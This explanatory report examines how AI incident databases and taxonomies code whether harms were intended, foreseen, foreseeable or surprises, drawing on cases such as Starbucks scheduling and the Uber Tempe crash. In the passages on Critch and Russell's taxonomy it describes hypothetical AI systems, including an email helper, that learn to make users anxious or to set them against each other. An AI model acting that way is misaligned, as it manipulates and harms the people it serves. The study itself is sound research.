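# Coding whether AI harms were foreseeable side effects or genuine surprises

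## Intended, foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseeable harm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a driverless car killing a pedestrian, a face-recognition match leading police to arrest an innocent person, and a chatbot telling a student to die. Researchers collect these incidents in public databases and sort them by type of system, type of harm and technical cause. Many also want to record whether the people responsible intended the harm, knew it was likely, should have known, or could not have known. They usually ask whether the harm was intended, but a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of this information.

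### Incident databases and their users

An incident database is a public catalogue of these events, built largely from news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020 and which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. It follows the example of US authorities, which record air and road accidents so that engineers need not repeat them. Editors attach each source document to an incident record with a short summary of the event. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into events. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. A hazard is a case where no harm has yet occurred.

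McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, names central banks, intergovernmental organisations, compliance start-ups, consultants and educators among those who rely on the AI Incident Database, and puts its active users in 2025 at over 400,000. Most of them need more than individual accounts, so someone has to code the incidents, which means reading each record and assigning it categories according to written rules called a codebook. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used such codes to compare incidents with what companies had told US investors. They merged three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016 and had two language models code each incident's type of risk. Of the 1,901 incidents that they could match to filings before and after the event, half involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed in neither filing. Their codebook also covers who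 suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisation was responsible, but not what that organisation knew.

An event's inclusion in an incident database doesn't show whether anyone intended or foresaw the harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to include documented harm whether it was accidental, negligent or malicious, and usually to leave their own reading of anyone's intent out of the description. Official definitions also depend on outcomes, not on what anyone intended or expected. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) set out the main ones in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death, serious damage to health, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a few other listed harms. Researchers who want to know whether harm was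 intended or foreseen therefore have to code that separately.

Distinguishing these kinds of harm helps policymakers choose a response. Governments can ban systems built to do harm, but testing standards are better for systems that fail because nobody checked them. For harm that no check would have caught, the useful measures come afterwards, such as a quick way for those affected to complain and get a decision reversed.

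### Aim, foresight and foreseeability

The question "Was it intended?" combines three separate questions: whether the responsible party aimed to cause the harm, whether it actually foresaw the harm, and, if it did not, whether it would have foreseen the harm with reasonable care.

Whether a party intended or foresaw a harm depends on what it aimed to do and what it knew. In an organisation, that knowledge is held by particular people and in particular documents. These facts may be hard to discover, but an internal memo or a test result could settle them. Such evidence alone cannot settle whether a harm was foreseeable, because the coder has to compare what the party did with what a careful party in its place would have done, and has to supply the standard of care for that comparison.

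The answers give four categories:

- *Intended harm* was the aim of the responsible party, or its chosen means. A developer builds an app that turns ordinary photographs of women into nude images without their consent.
- *Foreseen and accepted harm* is harm that the party knew was likely or possible, did not aim at, and went ahead in spite of. A bank switches on a fraud detector after its own tests show that the detector will freeze some honest customers' accounts.
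- *Foreseeable but missed harm* escaped the party's notice but would not have escaped reasonable care. A city buys a system to rank housing applications, never tries it on applicants who use wheelchairs, and finds a year later that it has sent them all to the bottom of the list.
- *Surprise* is harm that reasonable care would not have revealed, given what anyone could know at the time. Attackers fool an image classifier with a technique that no researcher had described when the developer released it, and that competent security testing would not have turned up.

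Real cases seldom fit neatly into one category, and the category can change with the date of the decision being judged. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set home care hours for disabled people, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the code. At launch, this looks like foreseeable harm that was missed. But complaints kept coming in while the system ran, and each one makes it harder to claim that nobody knew of the problem when later cuts were made.

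Two coders can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether the harm was foreseeable, because they apply different standards of care. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, describes a fictional chatbot that advises people about stress. Six months of testing show that users benefit and almost never regret using it. The bot then spreads far more widely than its makers expected, and whole groups of friends get the same advice to step back from whatever is bothering them and leave their jobs or colleges together. The test had never recruited groups of friends. One coder might record a surprise because no ordinary product test would have done so, while another might call the harm foreseeable because friends share free chatbots and somebody should have thought of that.

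Each code also applies to one party and one harm, not to the whole incident. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful voice impersonations of celebrities with software from ElevenLabs. Hoffmann classes this as misuse, in which only the user means to do harm. The users intended the harm, but for ElevenLabs it was foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on what the company expected, or should have expected, people to do with a voice cloner.

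In all three of those categories the harm is "unintended", because the party did not aim at it. It is also a "side effect", meaning a result that is neither the goal being pursued nor a means to it. Neither term shows whether anyone foresaw the harm, and authors use them for very different states of knowledge. Critch and Russell's "willful indifference" type of risk covers creators who knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of a goal like profit. Hoffmann uses "unintended side effects" for cases where a system works as designed but somebody failed to account for its setting, as when Amazon's search engine ranked products that spread vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. The same term can therefore cover a company that knew about the harm and carried on, and one that never looked for it. Hoffmann is aware of this problem and describes intentionality as a spectrum, from truly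 unforeseeable consequences through negligence and reckless disregard to obvious intent.

### Bentham, double effect and Merton

Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, distinguished aiming at a harm from merely expecting it. His example was the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. Bentham considered how Tyrrel's state of mind would change the classification of the killing. If the king's death never crossed Tyrrel's mind, or he thought there was no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the killing was intentional, but only "obliquely". If he wanted the king dead in order to rob the body, the killing was directly intentional, although the death was only a means. A result is directly intentional if the prospect of it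 helped move the person to act. This applies to a chosen means as well as a final goal, so the category of intended harm includes both.

In this part of his scheme, Bentham does not distinguish between an archer like the unintentional Tyrrel who never looked before shooting and one who looked carefully and had bad luck. He takes up heedlessness in the following chapter.

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect define intention more narrowly than Bentham. The doctrine, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with one bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale and another who bombs a military target, knowing that just as many civilians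 will die. On this view only the first intends the deaths, whereas on Bentham's the second intends them too, obliquely. If a codebook uses the term "intentional" harm without specifying which view to apply, coders could give opposite answers about a harm that everybody agrees the developer expected.

Even with the narrower definition, means and side effects can be hard to distinguish. Suppose a company learns that its email assistant keeps users coming back by making them anxious about their friends, and leaves it as it is. The anxiety could be described as a side effect of the company's success or as the means to it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and no proposed solution is generally accepted. Joshua Knobe also found that people are more willing to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. A coder who thinks badly of a company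 may well do the same, which is one more reason to ask about aim and foresight separately and to ask for evidence on each.

In his 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people who act with a purpose so often fail to foresee the results. They may lack knowledge, or make an error such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider anything beyond it, or feel bound by their values to act whatever follows. A public prediction can also change the course of events. Some ignorance produces surprises, while habit and haste mostly produce harms that a careful person would have foreseen. Merton also pointed out that finding things out takes time and effort, so it can be sensible to act without knowing everything. Any standard of reasonable care has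 to allow for that. "Unintended consequences" has since become the more common phrase, but it is worse for this purpose because it includes harms that the actor fully expected.

### The Model Penal Code ladder

Criminal lawyers have had to turn these ideas into rules that courts can apply. The best-known attempt is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American legislatures that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. It reduces the mental element of crime to four terms, ranked from most to least culpable (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

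A person acts *purposely* towards a result when causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* when they are aware that it is "practically certain". They act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* when they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from the conduct or care that the law expects. Purpose and knowledge fit the four categories of harm well, but recklessness and negligence fit them badly.

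| Category | Nearest rung | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Purposely | Little difference |
| Foreseen and accepted | Knowingly or recklessly | One category spans two rungs; a risk that someone knowingly and justifiably took has no rung |
| Foreseeable but missed | Negligently | Carelessness short of a gross deviation has no rung |
| Surprise | None | The ladder stops at negligence |

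The widest gap is in the second row. A developer who is practically certain that a product will injure people and one who knows of a one-in-a-thousand chance get the same code, because both foresaw the harm and went ahead. The penal code separates them by probability. Whether an incident codebook should too depends on whether coders can ever tell from the records how likely the developer thought the harm was. In the third row, the threshold differs. The penal code requires a gross deviation, but civil negligence generally does not, and neither does the category of missed harm.

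The legal levels of culpability are also cumulative, unlike the coding categories. Where the law requires only negligence, proof of recklessness, knowledge or purpose also suffices, so a prosecutor can set out to prove negligence without ruling out the more culpable states of mind. A coder has to choose one category and rule out the adjacent ones, which takes more evidence.

Another provision of the *Model Penal Code* worth borrowing treats a person as knowing that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe otherwise. Under such a rule, a developer who strongly suspects that the training data leaves out dark-skinned patients and decides not to check would count as knowing about the gap, though not necessarily as foreseeing the harm to patients.

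### Foresight and blame

Coding a harm as "foreseen and accepted" leaves open whether the developer was right to accept it, so the four categories do not rank guilt. The penal code can rank its terms that way because recklessness already requires that the risk be unjustifiable, and "foreseen and accepted" has no such condition. A hospital may adopt a screening tool knowing that it will miss some tumours, because the radiologists working without it miss more. General-purpose models involve a similar trade-off. Hoffmann notes that guardrails against phishing emails are likely to block harmless emails as well, and that a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful for anything else. Anyone who releases a useful model therefore accepts some misuse. Whether that is reasonable or disgraceful depends on the amount and severity of the misuse and on what the developer did to reduce it.

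The doctrine of double effect supports the same conclusion, although people often invoke it as an excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, foreseeing a harm without intending it is not enough to make the harm permissible. The good effect must be important enough to compensate for the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. The doctrine can justify giving a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing it could shorten the patient's life, but it would not justify giving a lethal dose to a patient with kidney stones.

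The code describes what a party intended, knew or could have known. Assigning blame also requires judging whether the risk was worth taking. Coders who skip that judgement will treat developers who test carefully unfairly. A company that tests its product thoroughly and records the results will foresee more of the harms that follow, so more of them will be coded as foreseen and accepted. The same harms from a rival that never tests will be coded as "foreseeable but missed" at worst, because the rival did not foresee them.

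## How AI incident taxonomies record intent and expectation

None of the main schemes for classifying AI incidents has separate categories for intended, accepted, missed and unforeseeable harm. Several record some information about intent, usually in one field with two main answers and a third for doubtful cases. They use similar labels with different meanings. "Intentional" can mean that somebody built a system to hurt people, that the harm was a predictable result of pursuing some other goal, or only that the software worked as its owner expected.

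### Expected behaviour and designed harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote two taxonomies for the AI Incident Database, known there as CSETv0 and CSETv1. The database's *CSETv0* page gives the definitions and results for the older taxonomy's field on "probable level of intent". Annotators chose "deliberate or expected" if it was at least highly likely that the system had acted "more or less as expected" from the perspective of "at least one of ...". They chose "accident" if the harm came from the system acting in an unexpected way, and "unclear" if the evidence was contradictory or too thin. Of 100 incidents, they marked 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected.

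Both main options describe how the system behaved, not whether anyone expected the harm. Software can do exactly what its developer expected and still hurt people in a way that nobody at the company had thought of. Read literally, the definition groups that case with an app built for harassment. Conversely, suppose a carmaker releases a pedestrian detector knowing that it will miss one person in every hundred thousand. Each miss is unexpected when it happens, so a coder could reasonably record an accident, although the company foresaw collisions of this kind. Only intended harm is classified fairly consistently in this field. Accepted, missed and unforeseeable harms can all be coded under either option, depending on whether the software malfunctioned.

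The words "at least one" widen the first option further. Another CSETv0 field lists up to three responsible parties, meaning those with operational control over the system or over the people who ran it. If a retailer runs a vendor's software and only the retailer expected what the software did, the incident still qualifies as expected, and the intent field doesn't show whose expectation counted. With a definition this broad, 4 in 100 is surprisingly few. Nearly all the incidents may have been malfunctions, or annotators may have given more weight to the word "deliberate" in the label than to the definition under it.

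In CSETv1, the question became "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the answer should show whether the designers meant the system to do harm and, if so, whether the reported harm was the one they expected. This lets a coder distinguish a weapon that hits its target from one that hits a school. But if a product wasn't meant to do harm, the answer is always "no". A bank that knew its fraud detector would freeze honest customers' accounts gets the same code as a developer whose product failed in a way that no test could have revealed. Most AI products aren't meant to do harm, so for most incidents this field doesn't show whether anyone foresaw the harm or could have.

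The question also differs slightly from its explanation, because it covers systems that someone "developed or deployed" to do harm, while the explanation mentions only design. A stalker who finds a victim with a commercial face-search engine has deployed it to do harm, but nobody designed it for that. Two careful annotators could disagree about this case because one relied on the question and the other on the explanation.

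In another CSETv1 field, annotators recorded whether the incident happened in a domain "where we could expect harm to occur". They based the answer on eight simpler questions, such as whether physical objects were present, whether the system belonged to the entertainment industry, whether anyone had deployed or sold it, and whether the event was a test under controlled conditions. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page explains that incidents with physical objects are more likely to involve injury or damage, and that developers' tests in controlled settings are less likely to expose anyone to harm. The field rates a type of setting, so it doesn't test whether a particular harm was foreseeable. Incidents involving two delivery robots on the same pavement would get the same answer even if only one company had tested its robot beforehand.

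According to CSET's (2023) documentation for the taxonomy, its staff annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently. The published charts cover topics such as sector, autonomy and the grounds of unequal treatment but leave out the question about intent, so they give no figure to compare with the 4 in 100 from CSETv0. In *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which sets out the framework behind CSETv1, CSET tells users to make their own version to suit their interests and the limits of their data. A field for foresight would be a natural addition.

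### Expected results of pursuing a goal

The scheme that now covers the most incidents began as a way to sort predicted risks. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. To classify the risks by origin, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts the ways an AI system might become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. Three of the causes are outside the system: people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, and the environment. The fourth is within the system, for instance when it becomes dangerous by improving itself. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "on purpose, after deployment".

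Slattery and colleagues tried these categories on samples of their risks over three rounds, revising them where risks didn't fit. The resulting causal taxonomy, usually called the MIT taxonomy after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where several of its authors work, has three fields. Entity records whether a human, an AI or something else causes the risk. Intent records whether the risk is intentional, unintentional or other. Timing records whether it arises before or after deployment. Because entity and intent are separate fields, a coder can combine "AI" with "intentional", whereas Yampolskiy's "on purpose" applied only to causes outside the AI system.

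The MIT taxonomy defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is unexpected. This definition of intent is much broader than the CSETv1 question. The bank with the fraud detector expected the frozen accounts, so that harm counts as intentional even though the bank never wanted it. Bentham would have called it obliquely intentional. Missed harms and genuine surprises both count as unintentional. The MIT field therefore comes close to recording actual foresight, and it would be the most useful of the single-field schemes if coders applied the definition strictly. But the guidance also describes unintentional risks as "unintended consequences". A foreseen side effect is both expected and unintended, so the guidance supports either answer.

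Coders of the original 1,725 risks recorded how each document presented a risk and avoided inferring intent themselves. This approach makes sense for a review of other people's frameworks, but the document in an incident database is usually a news article, and its author may not have had access to the company's records. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether taxonomies built for future risks can be adapted to past events.

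The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others. An automatic classifier that grew out of work by Simon Mylius assigned these codes. It rarely left intent undecided, placing only about 1% of incidents under "other", compared with 30% of the risks in the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed. CSET's human annotators had found 24 of their 100 incidents unclear, although they were answering a different question. News reports seldom show what a developer expected, so the low figure suggests that the classifier often labels incidents as intentional or unintentional when a cautious person would leave them undecided.

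The counts on the same page also show that the supposed intent was the AI's in at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents. The classifier named AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, a human in 281 and something else in 8, so at most 289 of the intentional incidents had a main cause other than AI. The true number with AI as the main cause could be much higher than 127. In the literature on future risks, about 8% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded were both intentional and caused by AI.

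The meaning of "intentional" is unclear in those 127 or more cases. The taxonomy's example is an AI programmed to deceive or show bias, where the intent is the programmer's. The word could also refer to the system's objective. A recommender trained to maximise viewing time might keep a teenager awake until three in the morning, which is a predictable result of that objective whether or not anyone at the company predicted it. A researcher studying what developers foresaw would have to recode these incidents from the reports.

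The MIT intent field also allows only one answer, although many incidents involve a developer, a deployer and a malicious user with different states of mind. Critch and Russell had already found this weakness in Yampolskiy's taxonomy. They objected that it assumed a system's creators shared one intention, when several systems built for different purposes may be involved.

### Intent as a spectrum

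Hoffmann partly solves this problem by asking who meant to do harm. The six "mechanisms" in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* came out of a close study of more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. Three of them count as intentional:

- *Harm by design*: the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose, and the user generally shares that purpose.
- *Misuse*: a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions.
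- *Attacks*: an outsider breaks or manipulates the system.

The other three count as unintentional. In an *AI failure*, the system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output. In a *failure of human oversight*, the people who should catch the system's mistakes don't. *Integration harm* comes from a system that works as intended in a setting that doesn't suit it. Chicago's gunshot detectors, for example, sent police out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911.

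Hoffmann regards intentionality as a spectrum, but the six mechanisms still fall into two groups, intentional and unintentional, so doubtful cases need a rule. The difficult choice is between harm by design and integration harm, because in both the system works properly and people suffer. Deciding with certainty would require knowing how the company made its decisions, which outsiders rarely do. Hoffmann therefore assumes that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This sensibly protects against unfair accusations, but "unintentional" then covers everything from a genuine surprise to reckless disregard that nobody has documented. Harm is also more likely to be coded as unintentional when a company keeps its deliberations private than when its emails come out in court.

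Hoffmann's unintentional group can include both harms that people failed to foresee and harms that they foresaw and accepted, as one case shows. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers nonetheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann classes this as a failure of human oversight, and so as unintentional. But such a high flag rate was a clear warning sign. If nobody at ETS noticed it, the harm was foreseeable but missed, whereas if someone noticed and carried on, the harm was foreseen and accepted.

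Hoffmann tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures were the largest group, with 89 incidents. In another 48, the reports didn't identify the underlying system, so Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to cause harm. Unlike in CSETv0's unclear cases, somebody clearly meant harm in these 48, and only that person's role is uncertain. The figures don't add up to 200 because one incident can involve several mechanisms. Hoffmann concludes that most incidents arise from unintentional mechanisms.

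### What the creators expected

Among these authors, only Critch and Russell give accepted harm its own category. Their taxonomy is a decision tree, modelled on safety engineers' fault trees, in which the answers at each branch cover every possibility. It starts from the condition that AI has contributed to society-scale harm, then proceeds by yes-or-no questions.

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market.
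2. Did the creators expect it to have no major impact on society? If so, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the type is "willful indifference". If they did, it is criminal or state weaponisation, depending on who they were.

The tree's third question concerns knowledge and its fourth concerns aim, so it separates two things that the other schemes combine. Critch and Russell illustrate the difference with invented companies. One releases an email helper that learns to make its users anxious, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. Its creators notice only years later, and wish they had asked people how they felt about their email. The other, X-corp, runs automated experiments and finds that it profits when users create problems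 for each other, because they then need its tools to solve them. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product does any good, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside audit is inconclusive because the system is too opaque. Both products harm their users in pursuit of growth, but only X-corp had warnings from its own staff.

The tree has no question about what the creators should have expected, so "Worse than expected" combines harms they should have foreseen with genuine surprises. A simple survey might have revealed the trouble with the email helper, yet the story is in the same category as harms that no survey would have found. People could also disagree about what X-corp "expected" when some employees were worried and managers were not listening. The third question concerns a *substantial* risk, so creators who knew of a small one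 and accepted it count as not having expected harm.

Two other widely used catalogues, whose definitions Sidhu and colleagues quote, define incidents without reference to intent or foresight. The OECD's definition covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to certain harms. A recent entry in its monitor, *AI System Failures Cause Major Losses for Starbucks and Pizza Hut* (2026), concerns a Pizza Hut franchisee that sued the company over a kitchen-management system called Dragontail, which the franchisee blames for late deliveries, cold food and more than $100 million in losses at 111 restaurants. The monitor's explanation of its label cites the system's malfunction. The choice between incident and hazard does not depend on whether Pizza Hut had any warning before the rollout.

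The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI and algorithmic controversies, defines an incident as a "known or unknown event" that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. Here "known" describes the event, not whether the developer foresaw it. The word doesn't refer to foresight in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy either, where annotators use "known" and "potential" to show how sure they are of a label.

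### The Starbucks scheduling algorithm

An older Starbucks case shows how these differences in wording affect how the same facts are recorded. The company used software from Kronos to allocate shifts according to predicted customer traffic. Hoffmann reports that workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and that their weekly hours varied dramatically, which made it hard to plan their lives or rely on their income. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 10* dates the incident to August 2014, when the *New York Times* described a 22-year-old barista and single mother trying to get through the month without a financial disaster. CSET's description in the same database adds that some managers used the software to cut labour costs, and that Starbucks would neither confirm nor deny using it.

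| Scheme | Code | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Unclear | Whether the system acted "as expected" |
| CSETv1 | No, if one applies the definition | Whether its designers meant it "to do harm" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Intentional, with AI as the entity | Whether harm was an "expected" outcome of pursuing a goal |
| Hoffmann's six mechanisms | Integration harm, hence unintentional | Whether harm was a goal or a "side effect" |
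| Critch and Russell's tree, by analogy | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Whether the creators "expect" a substantial risk |

The CSETv0 and MIT codes come from the incident's record, and the integration harm code is Hoffmann's own. The other two codes come from applying the definitions.

Hoffmann and the MIT classifier could agree about everything Starbucks did and still give opposite codes. Hoffmann thinks the company probably didn't adopt the software to cause hardship, and so treats the harm as unintentional. Under the MIT definition, harm can be intentional without anyone wanting it, if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Unstable hours are an expected result of fitting staffing to predicted traffic, because hours change whenever the prediction does. With AI recorded as the entity, the goal might be the software's objective or the company's wish to save money.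 The code is the same either way, and it would not show that any manager at Starbucks had thought about the baristas.

CSET's annotators could have defended "deliberate or expected" on similar grounds, since the software seems to have done roughly what a scheduling tool should do. They may have chosen "unclear" because Starbucks refused to confirm that it used Kronos. They were also unsure whether the event was an actual harm or a near miss.

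Hoffmann's line between goals and side effects is less firm than it looks. Online marketplaces including Naver and Amazon India allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products, and Hoffmann classes this as harm by design. But as in the side-effect cases, a company adjusted an algorithm to make more money and harmed other people. The best argument for treating the marketplace cases differently is that a rigged ranking works by pushing rivals down the page, so the harm is a means to the profit. Yet Starbucks saved money by calling workers in only when it needed them, and it is not obvious that their unstable hours were any less a means. This is known as the problem of closeness in the doctrine of double effect, and here it determines whether a case counts as intentional.

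Critch and Russell's tree can apply to Starbucks only by analogy, because they made it for harm to whole societies, not to one company's staff. The early questions are easy if "society" becomes "the workforce" and Starbucks stands in for the creators, although Kronos wrote the software. One company was accountable, and it must have expected a new scheduling system to make a large difference to its employees. The third question is difficult because it depends on whether managers in 2014 realised that the system would make people's lives unpredictable. If they did and went ahead, the code is "willful indifference"; if they didn't, it is "worse than expected". A coder cannot choose between them without internal evidence from before the rollout.

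The answer is clearer for later harm. By 2015, reporters had interviewed several baristas, and a Starbucks executive had sent store managers a memo urging them to "go the extra mile" to improve schedules, so the company could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. Yet "willful indifference" is an odd label for an organisation that is trying to fix something, however slowly. The tree has no separate category for a party that knows of a harm and is working to reduce it.

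Of the four categories, surprise is the hardest to defend, even at launch, because anyone who had considered the system from a barista's point of view would have seen that schedules tied to customer traffic would be unstable. There is no sign that Starbucks set out to hurt its staff, although a coder who regards the unstable hours as its chosen means of saving money could argue for intended harm. Otherwise, the choice is between harm that was foreseen and accepted and harm that was foreseeable but missed. CSETv1 and Hoffmann's scheme code both the same way, while the MIT definition separates them only if the coder knows whose expectations to consider.

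### Comparing shares of intentional harm

Published shares of intentional harm range from 4% to 51%, but they measure different things, so the differences are not evidence that AI is turning malicious. The CSETv0 figure is 4%. The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT taxonomy implies 42%, while the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, which covers more incidents, gives 51%. The repository's current tracker page gives about half. Hoffmann's sample implies at least 24%, because the 48 incidents that could be either harm by design or misuse are intentional in both cases.

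Differences in how doubtful cases were handled explain some, but not all, of the spread. CSETv0 set 24 incidents aside as unclear, the MIT classifier almost always assigned an answer, and Hoffmann resolved borderline cases in favour of "unintentional". Even counting every unclear incident in CSETv0 as deliberate or expected would raise that share to only 28%.

The incidents also differ. Among the 100 in CSETv0, the most common applications were decision support, autonomous driving and recommendation engines, and the most frequent developer was Google. These are mostly cases of established companies' products going wrong. In the MIT tracker, the AI system's most common purpose is making deepfake videos. Malicious actors account for 35% of incidents in the *Risk Classification Overview* but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents under that heading, 329 are in the category for fraud, scams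 and targeted manipulation, which also includes humiliating or sexual fakes.

The AI Incident Database's MIT page covers 988 incidents, 283 of them under malicious actors. The percentages in the *Risk Classification Overview* imply a total of about 1,200, which is roughly 230 more incidents, including 143 more under malicious actors. Nearly all of the malicious-actor increase comes from fraud and manipulation. Intentional incidents rose by about 200 over the same interval, and malicious actors can account for most of that rise but probably not all of it. Some of the remainder may be due to changes in the classifier. Its developers have revised it repeatedly, so even two figures from the MIT taxonomy are not strictly comparable. The developers do report that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as often as two human experts agree with each other.

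A larger number of reports also doesn't necessarily mean that fraud has grown by the same amount. Hoffmann warns that a database built on journalism over-represents events that attract attention, while quieter ones like integration harm may be missing. For example, a fake video of a celebrity selling an investment scheme is more newsworthy than a rota that changes every week.

This growth is a particular problem for anyone studying what developers foresaw. A deepfake scam is easy to code as intentional because the fraudster's intent is obvious. But the MIT taxonomy has no separate field for whether the company behind the video generator expected such scams or took reasonable steps against them. The share of intentional incidents can therefore rise year after year without any change in how carefully developers work.

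Two schemes can be compared fairly only on incidents coded under both, such as the Starbucks case, which has codes from CSETv0 and the MIT taxonomy. The overlap between those two is small because CSETv0 covers only 100 incidents. To track a trend over time, a researcher would need to apply one version of one scheme to the whole period, report fraud and deepfakes separately, and give the share of unclear cases.

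## Writing a coding rule for foresight

Before coding starts, a researcher adding a foresight field to one of these schemes must specify in the codebook whose foresight counts, at what date, how narrowly to describe the harm, how likely the harm must have seemed, and what to do when evidence is missing. If the codebook leaves any of these open, coders will decide for themselves and code the same facts differently. The hardest choice is how narrowly to describe the harm, because almost any harm is foreseeable in broad terms but almost none in full detail.

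### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The Volvo was running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 4*, with codes from four taxonomies. The MIT taxonomy codes give the AI as the main cause and classify the harm as unintentional, which leaves open whether Uber had foreseen the harm.

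Coders have far more evidence here than usual, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the car's data, its interior video and the company's records. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch discarded the history of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second, which Uber had programmed it to do so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

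Earlier decisions had left the car dependent on that operator. Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut the crew to one. It also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

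### Whose foresight counts

A reasonable compromise is to code a harm as foreseen by the company if the knowledge reached someone with the authority to change or stop the project. Counting any employee's foresight would let a single email settle the question, and in an organisation the size of Uber's self-driving unit, which had over 1,000 staff, somebody will have worried about nearly everything. If only the executives' foresight counted, a company could stay ignorant by discouraging bad news. A warning that never reached anyone with that authority is still evidence that the harm was foreseeable, since a careful company passes warnings on.

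Each code applies to one party, so a developer and a deployer need separate codes when they are different organisations. In Tempe, Uber was both the developer and the deployer. Volvo could have its own code, because it had enabled Uber to design the car so that the emergency braking would switch off.

What the rest of the field knew can show what Uber could have foreseen, but not what it did foresee. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists had documented "automation complacency", people's tendency to monitor an automated system poorly when it seldom fails. In 2017, the NTSB reported on a Florida crash involving driver inattention and overreliance on automation. Comparisons with competitors need more care. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, use two safety drivers, but that was about twenty months after the Uber crash, so a coder would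 still have to find out whether they did so in 2017.

### The cut-off date

The date of design is the fairest cut-off for a flaw that would be hard to remove later, but it excludes what the developer learned from testing. The release date includes that knowledge and is usually easy to find. It works well for a product that leaves the developer's control, but less well for a system that somebody runs for years and could switch off at any time. For that kind of system, the last chance to withdraw it is a better test of what the party was prepared to accept. It is also the harshest cut-off, because complaints may have accumulated by then, as they did over Arkansas's home care algorithm.

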